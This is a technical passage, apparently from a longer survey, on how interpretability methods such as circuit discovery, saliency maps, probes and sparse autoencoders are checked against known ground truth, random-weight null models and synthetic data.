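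They also tried to make the weights more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs differed noticeably from the original's. The original had stored each number's destination as a row of zeros with a single 1, while the compressed network apparently stored it as one number. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the more realistic weights.

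### Training a network to follow a program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained 85 transformers, each to imitate the internal computations of a different compiled network. It added one more for a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had described in GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

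Each working part of the compiled network gets a counterpart in the new transformer, and some attention heads are left without one. Training then relies on interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Let $H$ be the compiled network, $N$ the one in training, and $N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ the output on an input $b$ when component $V$ takes its activation from another input $s$. Write $\pi(V)$ for the counterpart of $V$, $U$ for a component with no counterpart, $y_b$ for the correct answer and $\ell$ for a measure of error. There are three losses:

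$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{interchange}} &= \ell\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\\
L_{\text{strictness}} &= \ell\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\\
L_{\text{behaviour}} &= \ell\big(y_b,\; N(b)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The interchange loss trains the new network so that a swap in it has the same effect as the matching swap in the compiled one. The behaviour loss keeps the ordinary answers correct. Earlier work used only these two losses. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss, which penalises the network if swapping a spare component changes the answer.

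A small example shows why the spare components need attention. Suppose the program calculates $3x + 2$, and the network adds three components: $3x + 2$, $x$ and $-x$. Only the first belongs to the circuit. For $x = 1$ the total is 5, which is correct. If the first component takes its value from an input of 4 instead, the total is 14, which matches the program after the same swap. So the network passes both of the older tests. But if only the second component takes its value from the input of 4, the total becomes 8 even though that component is supposed to be irrelevant, and the strictness loss would penalize this change.

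Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until every swap had the right result on held-out inputs, then measured how often swapping each component changed the answer. In most of the networks, swapping any circuit component changed the answer every time. Swapping a component outside the circuit almost never did, and no such component changed the answer more than 9% of the time. Networks trained without the strictness loss failed this check, because components outside the intended circuit often affected the answer.

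The answer key is still imperfect. In one network, a component listed as part of the circuit had no measurable effect when swapped, so a method that left it out would be scored as wrong even though leaving it out may be correct. The results also depend on the kind of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, in one network the median component outside the circuit changed the answer 75% of the time. Strict training requires only that the answer not depend on how such a component's contribution varies between inputs. The component can still supply a constant that later layers need, which setting it to zero removes.

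A published circuit is a much worse standard for testing these methods. Gupta and colleagues ran the same measurement on the GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found that some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. The first layer's MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time. The original analysis of the circuit hadn't covered that component, and later tests treated it as outside the circuit.

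### Scoring a recovered circuit

Most methods give each connection a score and keep those above a threshold. With a known circuit, a tester can count the connections that a method correctly keeps (TP), wrongly keeps (FP), wrongly drops (FN) and correctly drops (TN). Three rates follow:

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.
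$$

Suppose the letter-counting network has ten possible connections, and four belong to the circuit: input to MLP, MLP to head, input to head (because the head needs the positions), and head to output. Suppose a method ranks the ten like this.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the circuit? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

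If the method keeps the top four, three are right. Precision and recall are both 3/4, and the false-positive rate is 1/6. Keeping seven raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 4/7.

To avoid depending on one threshold, testers plot recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under this ROC curve. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. This example has $4 \times 6 = 24$ such pairs, and the true connection ranks higher in $6 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 20$ of them, so the area is about 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

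The area under the ROC curve can make a method look better than it is when true connections are rare. If 10 of 1,000 connections are in the circuit, and a method ranks 50 false connections first, followed by all 10 true ones, the area is 0.95 out of a possible 1, even though the top 50 connections are all wrong.

The list of true connections also depends partly on convention. When Geng and colleagues converted the InterpBench circuits to lists of connections, they kept every outgoing connection from each component, which lengthened one circuit's list from 30 connections to 587. Some of these may be unnecessary, but a method scored against the shorter list would be marked down for finding a needed connection that the list omits.

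### How the methods compare

The main methods differ in how they test whether a connection matters. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output. It removes each connection in turn and restores it if the network's score has moved by more than a set tolerance. This takes at least one run of the network per connection.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the shortcut from the previous section applied to connections. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write its score for a connection from $u$ to $v$ as

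$$
s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v},
$$

where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the activations at $u$ on the original and the contrasting input, and $L$ is the task score. The version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces the slope at a single point with the average slope at several points between the two inputs. In the earlier example of saturation, where the true fall was 0.878, averaging the slopes at just four evenly spaced points predicts 0.890.

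A third family of methods includes subnetwork probing and edge pruning. These methods learn a mask, which is a set of on-off switches for components or connections. The training objective is to turn off as many switches as possible while preserving the behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues tested ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing on their 16 main networks, scoring each method by the area under the ROC curve. They did not test edge pruning, but one version of subnetwork probing similarly learns a switch for every connection. ACDC scored significantly higher than every other method except EAP-IG, and EAP did poorly. Earlier tests, which relied largely on published circuits, had found no significant difference between ACDC and the version of subnetwork probing that learns switches for components. On the known circuits, a randomly chosen ACDC result beat a randomly chosen result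 from that version about 74% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC on these tasks. With only 16 networks, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate gap, so the result doesn't support their claim that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC.

The benchmark may also be unfair to EAP. EAP relies almost entirely on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result. ACDC instead tests connections by intervening on activations, which is also how Gupta and colleagues trained the circuits into the networks. But plain attribution patching also missed important components in ordinary language models, so EAP's weakness isn't just an artefact of InterpBench.

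The networks are tiny and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues suggest reading the results as a worst-case test, because a method that can't find the circuit here won't give faithful results on a large model. This inference is plausible for ACDC, but less so for a method that fails because of the unusually small slopes.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers more realistic models. It uses four tasks and five models, and has two tracks. In the circuit track, researchers submit circuits of several sizes, and the score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against size. If two methods both reach a faithfulness of 0.9 with a fifth of the connections, but only one reaches 0.8 with a fiftieth, that one should score higher. Attribution methods and mask-learning methods did best in this track. The other track tests whether a method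 can find where a model stores a particular variable. The test is to change the supposed variable and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. A supervised method called distributed alignment search did best in that track.

An open competition on this benchmark brought further gains. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well for finding circuits. By 2026 EAP-IG had become a common choice. Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs recommend it as the default among the thirteen circuit-finding methods in their software.

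The area under the ROC curve measures how closely a circuit matches the known one, while the area under the faithfulness curve measures only how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. In 2026 Geng and colleagues ran four methods on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained models, and measured how often the resulting circuits gave the same answer as the whole model. Each circuit was the same size as the reference circuit for its task, which was the known circuit for InterpBench and a published one for the other tasks.

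| Average agreement with the whole model | Ten InterpBench networks (range) | Who received something | Later year | Python documentation | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference circuit | 97.3% to 100% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 34.0% | 87.7% |
| EAP | 25.8% to 99.7% | 90.5% | 95.8% | 27.9% | 84.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.7% to 100% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 34.5% | 83.0% |
| ACDC | 96.6% to 99.4% | 94.7% | 98.7% | 36.0% | 85.5% |
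| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 93.9% to 99.97% | 85.6% | 99.8% | 37.2% | 33.1% |

For the task with years, the figures measure how often the circuit gave a valid later year. The published circuit for Python documentation reproduces only a third of its model's answers, which is another reason not to use published circuits as answer keys.

On nine of the ten InterpBench networks, circuits found by EAP-IG matched the whole model's answers better on average than the circuit that Gupta and colleagues had trained into it. On the tenth, they tied at 100%. The networks may do some computation outside their intended circuits, which EAP-IG picks up. Or several circuits may produce the same answers, as in the tiny XOR networks, and EAP-IG may find one that works especially well with the replaced activations. Agreement with the model's answers can't distinguish between these possibilities.

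### Explaining a circuit once someone has found it

A researcher who claims to have found a circuit has to identify the right components and explain what each one does. AgenticInterpBench, published in June 2026, uses the 84 labelled InterpBench circuits to test whether language models can explain the components' roles. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* reports results for four models.

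Each model is an agent that can write and run code. It receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it looks at the activations, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test it, and tries again if the test fails. It then sorts the component into one of five categories, writes a short description of its role, and says what the whole circuit does. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts. In a check on 68 component descriptions, the grades agreed well with those of human raters.

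| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category for a component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The categories are the easiest part, since always answering with the most common category would be right for 72 of the 163 components (44%). The descriptions, which are closer to what a safety case would need, were much weaker. The scores for the whole task may also overstate what the agents learned from the network's internals, because an agent can sometimes guess a task from its inputs and outputs alone.

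The stronger models usually started with a reasonable hypothesis. They went wrong later, when they planned an incomplete test, wrote code that failed, or never settled the question. Newer models are probably better at this kind of experimental work.

The design sensibly excludes the well-known GPT-2 task, because a language model might reproduce the published explanation from its training data instead of working it out. In a separate case study, the agents explained a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described 8 of the circuit's 10 components, and GPT-5.4 correctly described 6 and partly described 3. However, these descriptions were graded against earlier interpretability research rather than a known answer.

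### When the faithfulness score picks the worse circuit

Outside InterpBench, a researcher with several candidate circuits usually picks the one with the best faithfulness score. The October 2026 comparison of equally sized circuits by Geng and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, tests this rule. They call it a misranking when the circuit with the better faithfulness score matches fewer of the model's answers. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts and counted matching answers on 100 others.

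The table covers circuits that the four methods found in pretrained models, with three kinds of replacement values: activations from another prompt (resampling), averages over many prompts, and zeros. It gives the share of pairs that the faithfulness score misranked and, in brackets, the average loss in matching answers from following the score in those pairs.

| Method | Resampling | Average | Zero |
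|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would be wrong at most half the time, so with zeros the score is barely better than chance. Switching to another common score doesn't solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, three faithfulness scores all rated the worse circuit higher. Similarly, LaLonde's estimates for the PSID-3 women agreed with one another and passed the placebo test, but were wrong.

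Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still run during the test, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from a different prompt, averages or zeros. A circuit may score well because it still works with these unusual inputs, rather than because it accurately describes how the model normally works.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the worse circuit matched at least half a percentage point fewer answers. Without changing either circuit, they replaced some of the replacement values with the intact model's activations and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher. They tried up to 50 sets of restored connections for each pair and counted a success only if the same set also worked on the second group of prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5%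 of the groups of connections was enough, typically a single group with 17 connections.

### How strong is the argument?

The weakest point in Geng and colleagues' work is their criterion for a "better" circuit, which is that it matches more of the model's answers. They measure this with resampled activations outside the circuit, so if resampling distorts the faithfulness score, it can distort this measure as well. They did not check whether the "better" circuit was still better after they had restored the connections. They acknowledge that their results concern behaviour, and that a circuit can match a model's answers without being its actual mechanism.

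No simple fix is available. If a researcher restores every activation outside the circuit, nothing has been removed, so any circuit will match the model perfectly. The test therefore has to replace some activations, and every replacement gives the circuit inputs it wouldn't normally receive.

When the faithfulness score also uses resampling, it differs from the yardstick only in its prompts and in measuring output probabilities rather than final answers, so context distortion isn't needed to explain a misranking. Many of these misrankings are also close to ties. The median gap for pretrained models was 0.67 percentage points. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement values for each, that gap is two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt, and another 100 prompts could easily reverse it. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a gap of at least five points, which is fewer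 than 1% of all the pairs compared. The headline range of 13.2% to 24.4% is accurate, but it makes the practical danger of resampling look greater than it is.

The restoration experiment lacks a control. Nobody restored activations for pairs that the score had ranked *correctly*, to see how often that would produce a wrong ranking. Almost any disturbance might reverse the order of two nearly tied circuits, and the search allowed many disturbances. If each attempt had a 6% chance of reversing the order, fifty independent attempts would produce at least one reversal for about 95% of pairs. The real attempts weren't independent, and requiring reversals to hold on new prompts rules out some lucky results. But without the control, the experiment is stronger evidence that the rankings are sensitive to context than that context caused the errors.

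The right circuit is known in the InterpBench networks, so testing on them depends less on the measure used. Geng and colleagues swapped some of each known circuit's connections for others and compared these altered copies with the original. With resampling, a copy that matched fewer of the model's answers got a higher faithfulness score than the original in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any network. In those cases, the average drop in matching answers was at most 0.34 points. With zeros, the rate on one network was 71.7%, and the copies that beat the known circuit matched the model's answers 61 points less often, a gap too large for noise to explain.

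The poor results with zeros may be partly specific to InterpBench, whose networks sometimes rely on constants from outside the circuit. But zeros also did badly in GPT-2, on a task that requires completing a date range with a later year. Altered copies beat the published circuit in 55.6% of comparisons, with an average drop of 26 points.

A researcher who uses resampling will therefore usually pick a circuit that behaves about as well as the alternatives, while one who uses zeros may pick a much worse circuit without warning. Seth and colleagues point out that the choice of replacement can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, and that separate research groups have often built different choices into their software. When they have, their published faithfulness scores are not comparable, even under the same name.

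### What counts as the same circuit

Choices made before scoring also affect the results. In July 2026, Sheng and Fu published a comparison of two transformers in which much of the apparent agreement came from how they broke ties between attention heads.

Each network has over a thousand heads. Suppose only four in each score above zero, and a researcher lists the top ten. If the software fills the remaining six places with zero-scoring heads in numerical order, it will choose nearly the same six for both networks. The two lists will then overlap by about 60%, even if the networks have nothing in common.

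Sheng and Fu also extracted three different sets of components that a researcher might call "the circuit". The first is a compact set that is enough to preserve the model's predictions. The second adds the surrounding parts that read, write and route information. The third is what remains after pruning until the error reaches a chosen limit. These sets can differ considerably for the same network and task, so a claim that two models share a circuit means little unless the researcher says which set they extracted and how they compared the results.

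Some claims were more robust. Sheng and Fu trained models from different starting points and ranked them by relative circuit size. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction of the compact circuit and, for the two larger objects, when they changed how they represented attention heads. They also removed from one model the components that belonged to the circuit for proofs combining several rules but not to the circuits for the single rules. The model got worse at the combined proofs but kept most of its accuracy on the single rules. This result predicts the effect of changing the network, and a researcher can check it directly without first deciding which of the three objects is the real circuit.

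## What do feature and attribution methods report when the answer is known, or when there is nothing to find?

Some saliency methods draw nearly the same picture whether an image classifier's weights are trained or random, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find describable features even in untrained language models. Trained models usually score higher than random ones, but the gap is smaller than the gap between trained models and pure guessing. On artificial data where researchers know every feature, some SAEs recover almost all of the features and others almost none. An SAE that reconstructs its input well may still recover few of them.

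### Saliency maps of a network with random weights

Economists run a placebo test by applying an estimator where the true effect is zero. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a similar test for saliency maps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that influence a classifier's answer. Judging these maps by eye is unreliable. A map that traces the bird in a photograph looks right, but so does the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no classifier.

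Their main test starts with a trained classifier and its map for an image. They replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and redraw the map, then repeat this for each layer below until nothing the network learned is left. A map that depends on what the network learned should then look completely different. In a second test, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network on them. This network reaches more than 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising their shuffled labels, but does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

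| Method | How it scores a pixel | What happens when the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a tiny change in the pixel changes the answer | The map changes |
| GradCAM | A similar sensitivity, measured at the last convolutional layer | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | The map stays almost the same |
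| Guided GradCAM | The product of the previous two | The map stays almost the same |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | Sensitivity multiplied by the pixel's own value | The map looks similar, but its signs become unrelated to the original's |

Visual inspection can be misleading for the methods in the last row. They multiply the sensitivity by the image itself, so the outline of the bird remains visible whatever the sensitivities are. The old and new maps still ranked the pixels similarly when the researchers ignored signs, which distinguish pixels that count for the answer from those that count against it. With signs included, the correlation between the maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

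*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what a failure means, because the result depends on the images. In a photograph of one bird on a plain background, any method has little to highlight except the bird. The paper uses images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps for the trained networks looked different from their maps for a random network. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

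That is a fair defence of guided backpropagation as a method, but it doesn't help someone who has used it on an ordinary photograph. The map for that photograph would have looked much the same if the network had learned nothing, so it can't be evidence of what the network learned.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe is itself a trained classifier. If it predicts parts of speech accurately from a model's activations, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task on its own from the training examples.

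John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to tell these apart in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels from the same activations. No language model has learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

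$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a flexible probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, while a simpler one scores 95% and 70%. The flexible probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the simpler one, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Comparing selectivity as well as accuracy can change a conclusion. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective.

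### The dead salmon

A control task randomizes the labels and keeps the network. The main practical proposal of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to randomize the network instead of the labels. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested so many locations that some were bound to pass by chance and did not correct for this.

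The proposed test runs the whole interpretability method on the trained network and on $B$ copies with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on the $b$-th random one, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, $\hat p$ can fall below the usual 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained one, so the test need not take much compute. The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks.

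| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is clearly better | No layer is distinguishable |
| The part of speech of each word | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers are better |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | Far better | The final layers are better |

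Unlike a dead fish, a random network receives real text and responds to it. Even when every weight is random, the word "terrible" produces its own pattern of activations, and with enough labelled reviews, a probe can learn that this pattern goes with bad ones. The probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network worked out which reviews were bad.

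The paper largely accepts this. It warns against concluding that the outer layers of BERT contain no information about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in each word's representation and survives random layers. The quantity of interest is how much the trained network adds. In the test with place names, the model's input embeddings, which represent tokens before any layer processes them, explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this figure to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

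A larger test on film reviews might have found a difference between the trained model and random networks. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

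- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before any training
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets fresh random noise as its embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. To score each feature, they had a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) read texts on which the feature is active and write an explanation of it. The model then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. Chance would give a score of 0.5.

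In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in small models. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found in 2023 that such scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. The claim in the 2025 paper's title therefore holds in many settings but not all.

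The features themselves did differ. In random models they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The score measures how well someone can describe a feature, so the simple features of a random network, such as one that responds only to the word "however", earn high scores.

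Heap and colleagues also give the best defence of SAEs. Suppose the input $x$ is a sum of a few features from a large dictionary $D$, so that $x = Dz$ with most of $z$ equal to zero. If a random layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sum of the same few features, now pointing in new directions. An SAE that recovers $z$ from the random layer has found something real, though it comes from the text and not from training. In toy experiments, random networks with nonlinear steps appeared to preserve this sparse structure and perhaps even strengthen it.

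A test can avoid this problem by measuring how features depend on one another. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the Jacobian, a table of how much each feature after a computation changes when each feature before it changes. If training has organised the computation, each output feature should depend on only a few input features. The Jacobians were always substantially sparser in trained models than in random ones, even with ordinary SAEs. The gap was larger with SAEs trained to make the Jacobian sparse.

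### Random autoencoders on a trained transformer

It is also possible to keep the trained model and randomize the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature its direction in the space of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set one of these at random, froze it and trained the rest. In a softer version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

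The table gives their results for one common type of SAE, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probe columns show how accurately a classifier can detect a concept from the one or five most relevant features, where guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probe, one feature | Probe, five features | Causal editing |
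|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against the SAEs' 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but no single baseline achieves both scores. In their statistical tests across three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each test had only three training runs per version, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the versions are equal.

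The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and its probes were no better than guessing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore much closer to the score for doing nothing than to the trained SAE's 0.72.

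The version with the softer constraint did as well as the trained SAE on editing, but it is hardly random. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction would almost never have a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature. However, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction chosen by training, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the constrained decoder can learn a lot about the model's features.

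The frozen encoder is a cleaner test, because training can't change which patterns each feature responds to, only how strong a pattern must be to activate it. Its one-feature probes still reached 0.64, a margin over guessing about 60% as large as the trained SAE's. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features also got an explanation score above 0.7. So both scores give considerable credit to features that can't reasonably be called learned, though the headline claim of a match is too strong.

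Training the same SAE twice is a simpler check. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares such overlaps with the overlap between random dictionaries. When training compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between two runs was still within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries.

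### What passing a null test establishes

A method passes a weight-randomization test if its output changes when the network's weights are randomized. A program that converted the weights into a meaningless coloured pattern would pass, because new weights would give a new pattern. The test rules out methods whose output doesn't depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that the remaining methods describe the network correctly.

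These tests also measure only false alarms. A saliency method's output could change completely when the network's weights are randomized, and the method could still overlook the pixels that mattered most to the trained network. For a company searching for hidden objectives, a null test would measure how often the search reports an objective that isn't there, but not how often it misses a real one.

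Random weights are also an easy standard to beat, because a method may separate trained from random models without being able to tell two trained models apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, such as re-randomizing a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy. A partly trained copy can show whether a finding depends on the later stages of training.

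### Synthetic activations with known features

Researchers need data that contain something to find if they want to learn what a method misses. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from a known list of features, without using a language model.

1. Each of 16,384 features gets a random direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly.
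2. For each sample, the generator draws a set of weakly correlated random numbers. Feature $i$ becomes active if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how common the feature is. Some are hundreds of times more common than others.
3. A hierarchy then switches some features off. Two thirds of them belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent "dog" is, and two siblings are never active together.
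4. Each remaining feature gets a strength $c_i$, and the artificial activation is $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$, with $b$ a constant.

On average, 34 features are active at a time. The SAE sees only $a$. After training, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each learned direction $w_j$ with a different true direction so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and report the average over the pairs:

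$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert,$$

where $L$ is the number of learned features and $N$ the number of true ones. They also check how many different true features the SAE has found, and whether each learned feature is active on the same samples as its true counterpart.

Suppose there are two perpendicular true features, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and an SAE learns $w_1 = d_1$ and $w_2 = 0.8\,d_1 + 0.6\,d_2$. The best pairing gives similarities of 1 and 0.6, for a fairly high average of 0.8. But both learned features are closest to $d_1$, so the SAE has found only one of the two true features, and the second score, for the number of different features found, is 0.5.

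None of the five types of SAE tested was perfect. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, was the best at recovering features, but its overall reconstruction was poor. Another type, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each from what is left, reconstructed the activations well by exploiting slight overlaps between directions, without learning the true features.

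Korznikov and colleagues found an even wider gap between reconstruction and recovery in their own synthetic data, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. A fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each sample, recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible.

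When the features varied in frequency, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%. They found the common features but missed the rare ones. The rarest appeared about once in 300,000 samples, so ignoring it barely increases reconstruction error. This bias is a problem for safety work, where the feature of interest may seldom be active.

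Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs assume that activations are sums of sparse directions, and the benchmark makes this true by construction, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is sound if the task resembles the real one in other respects. But an SAE might also fail because the synthetic features overlap more than real ones do, or because it was trained too briefly.

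There is some evidence that the results carry over to real language models. Matryoshka SAEs also do well at probing there despite poor reconstruction, and the type that exploits overlaps again does poorly at probing despite good reconstruction. TopK is a counterexample, because Korznikov and colleagues found that on real activations its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of other types. They attributed its success on their synthetic data to the simplified set-up.

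The ranking can change even on the same synthetic data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with their own training settings and a slightly different score, Matryoshka came last of four, behind the BatchTopK type it had beaten in the original tests. A known answer removes one source of disagreement, but which method ranks first can still depend on the training settings and score.

### Do the standard scores track the known answer?

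Researchers who develop SAEs mostly compare them on real models, using a suite of tests called SAEBench. Nobody knows a real model's true features, so these tests measure abilities that a good SAE should have. Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

Two metrics, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, did badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the SAE features most relevant to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether a classifier for that category loses more accuracy than classifiers for other categories. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that researchers have deliberately biased, for example by training it on data in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

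With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAE trained for longer. On synthetic data, when the test removed many features at once, the bias-removal score became negatively correlated with how well the SAE had recovered the true features, so a developer who chose SAEs by that score would have tended to pick the worse one.

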